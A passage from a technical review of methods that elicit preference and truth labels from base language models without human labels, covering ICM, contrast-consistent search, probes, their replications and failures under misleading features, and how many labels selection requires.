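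Self-preference is a further problem when a prompted model judges its own responses, as in Garg and colleagues' training experiment. A model that has learned that Schrödinger's cat illustrates entanglement will tend to write that and then approve of it. Using pairs of responses by one outside writer, matched in length and style, avoids much of this problem, but the pairs can still be too easy to judge if the writer put the errors in on purpose. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes a chatbot made naturally than with ones it made on request.

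## Experiments that label pairs by internal consistency alone

A base model may score near chance as a judge because it can't rank the responses or because the prompt hasn't made the task clear. Solved examples would clarify the task, but they are preference labels. Wen and colleagues avoid using them by having the base model label a large set of pairs, then searching for the labels that are most consistent with one another. They published this method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), in June 2025 and later revised the paper. Their results are the best-known evidence that a base model can supply its own preference labels, although much simpler methods have since come close to matching them.

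### How ICM scores and finds labels

ICM works on claims that are either true or false. For a comparison, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. To assess one label, the algorithm puts all the other claims and their current labels into the prompt and looks up the probability the base model gives to the label in question. Adding up the log-probabilities for every claim gives the set's mutual predictability:

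$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims})$$

Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label and D is the whole labelled set. If the labels follow a standard the model recognises, each label is easy to predict because the others reveal that standard, whereas haphazard labels are hard to predict.

A set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict, because language models tend to continue a pattern in the prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore penalise contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and neither can two solutions to a maths problem that end in different answers. The full score is

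$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where I(D) counts the contradictions and α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements, for which the labels false, true, false, true score well. The same pattern appears with the claims (1) 7 + 5 = 11, (2) 7 + 5 = 12, (3) 9 + 4 = 14, and (4) 9 + 4 = 13. The probabilities in the table are invented.

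| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| All false | 0.95, 0.4, 0.95, 0.4 | −1.94 | 0 | −97 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| All true | 0.6, 0.95, 0.6, 0.95 | −1.12 | 2 | −60 |

Labelling everything false breaks no rule, since two answers to a sum can both be wrong, but it makes the labels for claims 2 and 4 hard to predict. The reversed labels in the third row also break no rule, and they follow a single standard. They score lower only because the base model already associates the word "true" with correct sums. Similarly, ICM can find the more helpful response only if the base model already associates the word "helpful" with something close to what raters mean by it.

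The contradictions in the last row lower the score by only 4 of the 60 points (the formula counts each pair twice). Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score still leaves many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question, since 2,000 claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them. The search starts with random labels on about eight claims and then repeats these steps:

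1. Pick a claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that are logically linked to claims already labelled.
2. Give it the label the base model finds most probable, given the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T).

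The last step lets the search escape a poor start. T begins at 10 and falls slowly, so the search at first keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 points, but only about 1% of them after 2,000 steps. In a test on questions about common misconceptions, starting from entirely wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy.

### Why consistent labels might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They analyse a close variant of mutual predictability, in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. The log-probabilities of these predictions add up to the log-probability of the whole set of labels, so the most coherent set is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. The information about which labels are right comes from pretraining, so what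 the model learned there limits how good the method can be.

One of their examples shows that the most coherent answers needn't be the most popular ones. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. On burgers, half of that 70% use mustard and half use something else. On fries, half use ketchup and half use something else. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, because the other 70% split evenly among four combinations, at 17.5% each. If judgments of responses work the same way, ICM could label pairs according to the taste of a minority whose judgments are very consistent, rather than that of a majority whose judgments vary more.

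The theory also proves a bound on accuracy, but the bound needs some correct labels. Let χ be the log-probability of a set of labels in bits. With 95% confidence, the set's accuracy on N randomly chosen items with known answers differs from its overall accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2 20}{2N}}$$

If the model gives 1,000 labels an average probability of 0.87, χ is about −200. With 1,000 known answers, the bound is 45 percentage points. With 100, it is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues leave the case with no known answers as a conjecture. Their theory explains where the information could come from, but experiments have to test whether a pretrained model's concept of helpfulness matches that of raters.

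### The Alpaca test

The test closest to ordinary reward modelling uses the Alpaca comparisons. In one comparison, the user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A refers to an attached puzzle, and Response B begins by describing the 9 × 9 grid and how to fill it in. Wen and colleagues used ICM with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to label 2,048 training items, then fine-tuned the same model on those labels. They tested it on 933 other items, taking the majority choice of four raters as correct.

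The table compares this with fine-tuning on labels from other sources. In the GSM8K task, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B was used for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other tasks.

| Source of the labels | Alpaca | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% | 77.0% | 90.9% |
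| People or the benchmark | 65.5% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 65.2% | 75.1% | 81.9% |

For Alpaca, the labels in the second row are single human choices, which are noisier than the majority votes in the test. ICM's lead of 2.5 points is 23 of the 933 test items, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. ICM's labels were therefore about as useful as one person's, and possibly a little better. The base model scored only about 50% when simply prompted, so this is still remarkable. Wen and colleagues thought the results "clearly too good to be true", so they reran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another base model.

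Part of the 68% may come from length. The likelihood rankings of the Alpaca comparisons suggest that always choosing the longer response would score nearly 60%, and a base model could easily use length as its consistent standard. A better predictor could also score above 68%. A single Alpaca rater matches the majority of three others 66% of the time. If raters were equally reliable on every pair, a perfect predictor would match the majority of four about 83% of the time, with ties broken at random. That maximum would be much closer to 66% if some pairs were obvious and raters were equally likely to choose either response on the rest.

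The TruthfulQA result isn't fully label-free. In a January 2026 reanalysis of ICM, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset came from the benchmark labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule required them to share a label. A model that can identify Rome as a capital can then mark all four false, even if it can't judge the others. This problem doesn't affect the Alpaca comparisons, where the only rule is that two opposite claims can't both be true.

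Wen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier label-free method that looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a claim and its negation get opposite scores. It reached 67.0% on GSM8K but only 53.0% on Alpaca, even when they chose the best layer and the better of the two directions afterwards. Consistency between a claim and its negation was apparently not enough to identify helpfulness, because many features meet that condition.

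### Errors that follow a standard

Because models can often learn from noisy data, Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well as ICM's. They added random errors to the benchmark labels until those were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in the prompt for the base Llama models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

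This is probably because ICM's errors are not random. Suppose each set has 100 labels, 25 of them wrong. If ICM's labels all follow the base model's own standard, even the wrong ones help identify that standard. Random errors follow no standard, so they make the task less clear. The control is therefore good evidence that ICM selects a standard the base model already had, and that this standard only partly matches the raters'.

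In the poem test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems and Llama 70B labelled them with ICM. The raters preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun, a standard unrelated to Llama's own. A preference for the sun would have made the labels perfectly consistent, but the search didn't find it. The search apparently finds a feature only if the model connects it with the question.

This also shows how much the wording of the question contributes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the first version, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input such as a task description. For Alpaca, the phrase "more helpful and harmless" narrows the standard before the search begins.

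Preference labels can also be less accurate than what the model already knows. In another test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators got 60% of the test pairs right and only 53.8% of the training pairs. Training on ICM's labels gave 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% from training on the true labels. This isn't a preference task, but it shows that human labels can fail to pick out a concept when the annotators can't see the distinction.

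### Reward models for Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train assistants, and the two versions of their paper reached different conclusions. In the first version, they drew nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used to train the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 of them with ICM, and a reward model trained on those labels labelled the rest. They then trained a final reward model on the labelled comparisons. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on the production human labels.

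They then trained two assistants from Claude 3.5 Haiku's base model, one with each reward model, for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the other, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the one trained on human labels. Still, the paper concluded that the label-free reward model and assistant both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

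In the revised paper, Wen and colleagues made a weaker claim, based on tests of a stronger model. They trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet using 5,000 pairs, then used them for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant trained with ICM's labels matched the one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

For production data, the revised paper also replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. A single response can be thousands of tokens long, so the other labelled pairs don't fit in the prompt. This version of ICM splits the data into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group.

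The benefit of human labels is clearer in the reward models' scores. With 5,000 pairs, the reward models trained with ICM averaged 69% on RewardBench for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both higher than with 512 human labels. With 5,000 human labels, the Sonnet reward model scored higher than its ICM counterpart, while the Haiku one scored slightly lower. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, one chat and one maths, on which most of the reward models were near chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

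If labels create a distinction, we'd expect near-chance accuracy without them and a clear gain once there are enough. The same pattern could also mean that Claude 4 Sonnet already represented the distinction and ICM didn't find it. Either way, 512 human labels should be enough to select a salient concept, so the later improvement is hard to explain as the labels only selecting such a concept.

The losses on maths and code are compatible with the finding that prompted base models do better on code than on chat, because the two sets of tests differ in difficulty. The tests of prompted models measured whether they could recognise errors at all, and many of the errors were simple bugs. The Claude tests compare ICM with good human labels, which can reflect errors the model misses when it gives a verdict without working through the solution.

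### Examples with random labels

Examples with randomly assigned labels show a judge the format of the task but contain no information about quality, so any improvement they bring must come from what the model already knew and from the wording and format of the examples. Random labels are therefore a clearer test of selection than ICM, whose search gradually adds information about quality to the labels.

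Researchers have run this test before, outside preference research. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Pan, Gao and colleagues refined this result in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) by distinguishing recognising a task, which random labels allow, from learning a new rule, which requires correct ones. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was above chance even for small models but hardly improved with larger models or more examples, whereas accuracy with correct labels did improve.

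*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models' predictions eventually got significantly worse as the number of randomly labelled examples grew, possibly because the models started to treat the noise as evidence about the task. The best test of selection therefore uses only a few random examples, enough to show the format but too few for the model to learn that the labels are meaningless.

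Shrivastava and colleagues tested prompts with randomly labelled examples on ICM's datasets. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to within one point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples, so almost all of the benefit came from showing the model the task and its format. Correct labels did help on GSM8K, where four randomly labelled examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 10 points, to 61%, and correct labels raised it to about 68%.

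Some of the base models' poor scores without examples came from a stray space at the end of the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before the word, so a separate space followed by a word was rare in its training data. As a result, the model mostly predicted numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random examples.

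The true-or-false format can also hide a model's ranking. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80% for the claim that A is better and 60% for the claim that B is better. It answers "True" both times and gets 50% accuracy, although it favours A. Shrivastava and colleagues fixed this by marking the claim with the higher score true and the opposite claim false. Fine-tuning on the base model's unaided answers, corrected in this way, almost matched fine-tuning on benchmark labels for Alpaca and GSM8K.

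They also tested a method that repeats the process a few times. The model first labels some items without any examples. Eight of those answers then serve as examples for labelling new items, and the new answers become the examples for the next round. After each round, the researchers enforce consistency between opposite claims. The table shows how much of the gain from benchmark labels each method achieved, across the datasets:

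| Method | Used as examples in the prompt | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated labelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The fine-tuning figures in the first row come from training on the answers the model gave after seeing random examples, not on coin flips. Neither method directly maximises mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues regard as the most important part of ICM. Repeated labelling may increase it indirectly, because the model bases each new label on earlier ones.

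The original search was also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran Wen and colleagues' code on Alpaca, with settings Wen's team had confirmed, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 items. Identifying the peak requires correct labels, so a label-free method can't use it as a stopping point. Each step also requires a prediction for every item labelled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 items with the 70B model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

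The failed rerun weakens the case for ICM as an algorithm but not the case for selection. If a random example or a few rounds of relabelling can bring out most of the same ability, the base model's standard for Alpaca responses must be easy to elicit. This may be harder with other data. The Alpaca data contain about as many true claims as false ones and no obvious feature that competes with quality. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these methods do much worse when such conditions don't hold.

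### What 30,000 labels add

The strongest evidence against pure selection comes from the same reanalysis. Wen and colleagues had used only about 2,000 training items per task, although more than ten times as many were available for GSM8K and Alpaca. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 items with benchmark labels, accuracy rose by about 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50 and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size.

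If labels only had to indicate which existing concept to use, 2,000 should have been more than enough even with noisy raters, and another 28,000 should have added almost nothing.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. On GSM8K, the model could be getting better at checking solutions. On Alpaca, it could be learning more precisely how raters weigh accuracy, detail and length, which would require many labels even if the model already represented each quality separately. It could also be learning the habits of this particular group of raters. Testing the larger model on pairs labelled by different people would help show whether it has learned a better general standard or has become better at imitating one group.

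A less interesting explanation is that fine-tuning uses labels inefficiently. A perfect learner could identify the right concept from a few hundred noisy examples, but gradient descent may need thousands, particularly if the model starts to memorise errors. This could account for some of the 10 points. It's less convincing for Alpaca, where the model already applied a reasonable standard after one random example. Selection seems to explain most of the gain from the first 2,000 labels there, while further gains depend on information from the raters.

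### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, from January 2026, applied ICM to moral judgments. It used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. The first test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." With ICM, all four models agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time. Without it, Llama 8B was only slightly above chance and Llama 70B scored about 75%. ICM also beat the chatbot versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples.

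Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched or slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels. However, according to the study, the human-label baseline started from the chatbots, while ICM started from the base models, so the two differ in more than their labels. The study also didn't test random examples. Since one random example helped so much on Alpaca, some of the improvement over plain prompting may again come from showing the model the format.

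A second test measured social bias. It combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, for example that women have the right to equal pay. The base models made errors on 11.97% of them, the chatbots on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. The improvement is real, but the test suits ICM. ICM rewards labels that can be predicted from each other, and claims that differ only in the name of a group are easiest to predict when they share a label, so ICM will tend to treat the groups alike. Some of the supposed errors may also be accurate descriptions of the world. A model could reasonably doubt that people from North Korea are entitled to a fair and public hearing, and error rates were much lower when the claims said what rights people should have.

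The preprint of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* also describes a reward model trained on about 199,000 Norm Bank items. ICM labeled 4,000 of them, and those labels were used to label the rest. The reward model reached 71.3 to 75.4%, close to one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against an assistant trained with the human-label reward model, but the preprint doesn't identify the judge. The conference version omits this experiment.

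The results on ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, are more informative because they separate different kinds of judgment:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 65 → 86% | 67 → 96% | – |
| Duties and fairness | about 58 → 80% | – | under 80 → 94% |
| Which of two events is more pleasant | 52 → 60% | 49 → 60% | 76 → 82% |

The figure before each arrow is for the base model with a plain prompt, and the figure after it is for ICM. Mistral's 96% is high enough that it may reflect memorisation, because ETHICS has been public since 2020 and some of its scenarios came from Reddit.

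ICM helped least on the last task, the only one that compares two options, as preference labels do. In one pair, someone spends the afternoon playing hide and seek with a younger brother. In the first version the brother giggles every time he is caught, and in the second he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Nobody does anything wrong in either version, so recognising wrongdoing doesn't help. The choice is between the brother's enjoyment and a quiet afternoon. The two smaller models agreed with the human labels on only 60% of such pairs.

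## Tests with features that mislead the model

On the Alpaca comparisons, a base model given one example with a random label ranked responses almost as well as it did with correctly labelled examples. This could be because the model already has a concept of a better response, or because it sorts by some other feature, such as polish or confidence, that usually favours the same response. A label-free method finds whichever feature the model sorts by most readily. That feature tends to match the labels on ordinary test sets, but it didn't in the poem test of Wen and colleagues, where accuracy fell to chance.

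Accuracy on ordinary data can't show which of the two explanations is correct, so researchers have built datasets in which a conspicuous feature is unrelated to the right answer.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced CCS to find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS runs the model on the question followed by "Yes" and again on the question followed by "No", and records the final hidden state each time. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", to remove the difference that comes only from the last word. It then fits a linear function that turns the two hidden states into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each answer is true. For each question, the loss is

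$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises answering 0.5 every time, which is an easy way to make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for prompting the same models and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the labels to pick the better of the two readings, which adds one bit of information per test.

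Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent. However, a simpler method that ignores consistency did almost as well, averaging 70.1%. It uses the first principal component, the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" states vary most. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that truth is salient in language models. It also suggests that the consistency condition contributes little, and that both methods work when truth is the most prominent difference in the data.

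Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has a given property, and the values are swapped when it doesn't. This holds for any yes-or-no property, such as having an even number of words. The proof doesn't show that a linear function of the hidden states can express every such property, or that training would find that function, so they also ran experiments.

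In one test, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to the base model Chinchilla 70B, and the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They added a sentence to each prompt saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at classifying the reviews themselves.

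This version of the test is a little unfair, because the prompt also included statements that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. A model that is good at predicting text should predict that the next speaker will agree with her. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

A subtler experiment avoids both problems. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where Alice had not given an answer, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly got the topic right.

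Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The hidden states therefore still contained the right answer when the label-free methods missed it, and training on labels let the probes find it.

### Maths, politics and rude comments

Canavan and colleagues ran harder tests on base versions of Llama 3.1. They tried prompts with no examples, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues' method of repeated labelling. They also tried CCS, the first principal component, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which they hoped would carry over to harder questions.

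The first test used the 8B model and pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect. The model had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. In each version of the test, the researchers gave one solution in every pair an extra feature, choosing the solution at random:

| Feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
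| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement caused the largest drop because it is the most salient of the three features. But a professor's answer is normally good evidence. If a model can pick the correct solution 70% of the time unaided, and professors are right 90% of the time, it should follow the professor whenever the two conflict. In this dataset the professor was right only half the time, and nothing in a prompt without labels could show this. Some of the drop may therefore come from reasonable reliance on a source that the researchers had made unreliable.

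That excuse doesn't apply to the second test, which used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement was labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones, as they should. Nearly every method's answers still did so with a prompt about whether the statement was correct.

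An 8B model may lack the information needed to judge whether a politician's claim about unemployment is true, so low accuracy on the facts isn't surprising. But missing information alone would produce answers unrelated to either label. The methods apparently relied on a feature that the model could detect, even though the prompt specified a different one.

The third test used comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated labelling gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Repeated labelling didn't succeed on the political statements, so it isn't a general solution.

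Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods, but no combination worked reliably across the tests. They trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons together. Separately, they added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the number comparisons. Only combinations of many principal components avoided following political leaning on the political statements, and they still followed toxicity on the comments. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence reduced accuracy when the prompt included the professor's answer.

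### Unbalanced data and questions without a right answer

Most test sets contain as many true claims as false ones, and CCS relies on this balance. If every claim in the training data is false, "Yes" is always the wrong ending and "No" is always the right one. Subtracting the average of the "Yes" group and of the "No" group from their members should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

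Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0 to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and the principal component did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as on balanced data or better, which is harder to explain. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, so some information about correctness remains after the subtraction.

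The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. With M for the maths scores, P for the political scores and μ for their averages, the researchers measured relative confidence as

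$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_M-\mu_P)^2}$$

This percentage is close to 100% when the political scores cluster around the middle of the maths scores, and 50% when the two sets of scores are distributed identically. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was below 60% for every method that lacked labels for the task. If the two sets have equal averages, a result below 60% means the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores. Some of these methods ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

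The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics. Repeated labelling marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team. A probe trained on labels that gave political claims a target of 0.5 did much better, so labels can train a method to rate such claims as neither true nor false.

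### How far this applies to preferences

These experiments test truth, topic and tone. Even the maths pairs, which look like preference data, are labelled only by which solution is correct. Unbalanced data is mostly not a problem with preference pairs, because putting the better response first half the time makes half the claims true. It would be a problem if a model graded responses one at a time and nearly all were acceptable.

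Overconfidence about questions with no right answer is likely to be a bigger problem for preferences, since raters often disagree about length, layout and taste. A label-free method could favour one side of such a disagreement as confidently as it marks a factual error, much as repeated labelling did with the liberal answers.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the principal component method to pairs of responses. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by people, it reached an F1 score of about 0.8, similar to a probe trained on labels. (F1 combines two kinds of error and is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced.) Both kinds of probe did worse on pairs designed to fool language models used as judges, but they usually lost less accuracy than prompting did. All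 the models had been trained further after pretraining, usually on preference data as well, so the score of 0.8 doesn't show how well a model ranks responses before any training on preference labels.

Maiya and colleagues also fitted probes for Llama 3.1 70B on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging summaries to choosing story endings. Probes fitted without labels mostly pointed in similar directions across datasets, while those fitted with labels pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The shared direction may mark the answer the model predicts will follow a given prompt. If so, the method would reproduce whatever standard the prompt evokes, including its mistakes. Labels often improved accuracy further, especially on judgments of text quality. Maiya and colleagues attribute the larger gains there to those judgments being more subjective.

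### Better, approved or typical

A model that ranks responses well could be ranking them by how good they are for the user, by whether raters would approve of them, or by how closely their form and wording match those of typical good answers. On most pairs, all three standards give the same ranking.

Suppose raters approve the better response on 90% of pairs. A model that always picks the better response then scores 90% against their labels, and so does a model that predicts their approval but makes a random mistake on one pair in ten. On the pairs where raters approve the worse response, the first model scores 0% and the second 90%. RM-Bench's hard comparisons set correctness against style, but not against what raters believe.

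The three standards can all give different results on the same pair of responses. Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north. Response A is "Rome is further north than New York." Response B is "New York is further north than Rome." A is correct, because Rome lies at about 41.9° north and New York at about 40.7°. Many raters who didn't check would probably approve B, because New York has colder winters. Neither response looks more like a good answer, because both contain the same words.

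With only two responses, three standards can give three different verdicts only if one of them is a tie. Adding a neutral sentence to one response, such as "Latitude measures distance from the equator, so it settles the question", breaks the tie:

| Standard | No extra sentence | Extra sentence in A | Extra sentence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | A | A | A |
| Approved | B | B | B |
| Typical | Tie | A | B |

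This assumes that raters are confident enough in their mistake to ignore the extra sentence. A researcher would need many such questions. They would also first have to check that the model can give the latitudes of both cities, because a model that makes the same mistake as the raters would pick B even if it used the first standard.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides some evidence about the third standard. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked 7-billion-parameter models which of two short stories was better, and used the average log-probability of each story's tokens to measure how predictable it was. The base version of OLMo-2 slightly preferred the more predictable story, by about 2.3 percentage points on an average pair. The base version of Mistral slightly preferred the less predictable one, by an amount consistent with no preference. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO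 hardly changed these results. The estimated preference for predictable stories never grew by as much as one point, although with only ten writing prompts the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

Both base models also reliably ranked a story above the same words in random order. So for fiction, a base model's answer to "which is better?" seems to depend on more than the text's predictability. This tested only predictability, and a response can look like a good answer in other ways, such as having headings or an authoritative tone.

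Familiarity seems to matter more in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of language models used as judges. The judges favoured responses from their own model family and assigned them about twice the probability per token that they assigned to other responses. Accounting for probability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The study does not establish whether probability causes the preference, and a response could be both more probable and better.

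### What labels can settle

Preference labels can distinguish what raters approve of from what merely looks like a good answer, provided the data include pairs on which the two differ. But when raters approve of the worse response, the label favours that response, so the labels can't distinguish what is better from what raters approve of. More labels of the same kind only strengthen the evidence for the wrong standard. If 2% of pairs are like the one about Rome, 1,000 labels include about 20 such pairs and 100,000 include about 2,000.

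Adding raters helps when their mistakes are independent. If each of five raters has a 30% chance of picking the worse response, the majority picks it only 16% of the time. But if 70% of all raters wrongly believe that New York is further north, a majority of five picks the worse response 84% of the time, and a larger panel would pick it even more often.

Raters share tastes as well as factual errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people who label preference data systematically favour familiar text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined a sample of training data and found that raters picked the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. In the labels themselves, the responses that raters approve of therefore also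 tend to be the more typical ones.

Training on preference labels can even give a reward model a bias that raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used pairs in which one response was a rewrite of the other with more of a feature such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). In ordinary training data, better responses may also have more of these features, so a reward model can learn to favour them for the same reason that a label-free method can pick out the wrong feature.

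Better instructions and better-chosen pairs both help. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, people who had checked responses for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always labeled worse. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The researchers set those labels by a rule based on their own judgment of which features were undesirable. A label on the Rome pair would likewise help only if the labeler had checked a map.

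## Experiments that vary the labels or the base model

If preference labels only select a concept that a model already has, a few hundred of them should bring a reward model close to its full accuracy. Two models that start with different concepts of a good response should also remain different after training on the same labels. Researchers have tested the first prediction by varying the number of labels, and the second by varying the base model.

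### How many labels selection needs

Suppose a network already computes a million features, one of which matches what raters mean by a better response. Identifying it takes about 20 bits of information, and a label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most

$$1 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

so about 106 labels would be enough if every pair were ideally informative. With a billion features, the number would rise only to about 160.

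Real pairs are less informative, because a wrong feature often agrees with the right one. Suppose a learner picks the feature that matches the most labels. If a wrong feature disagrees with the right one on a share d of pairs, the chance that it matches at least as many of n labels is at most

$$(1 - 0.134\,d)^n$$

With a million wrong features, these numbers of labels keep the chance of picking any of them below 1%:

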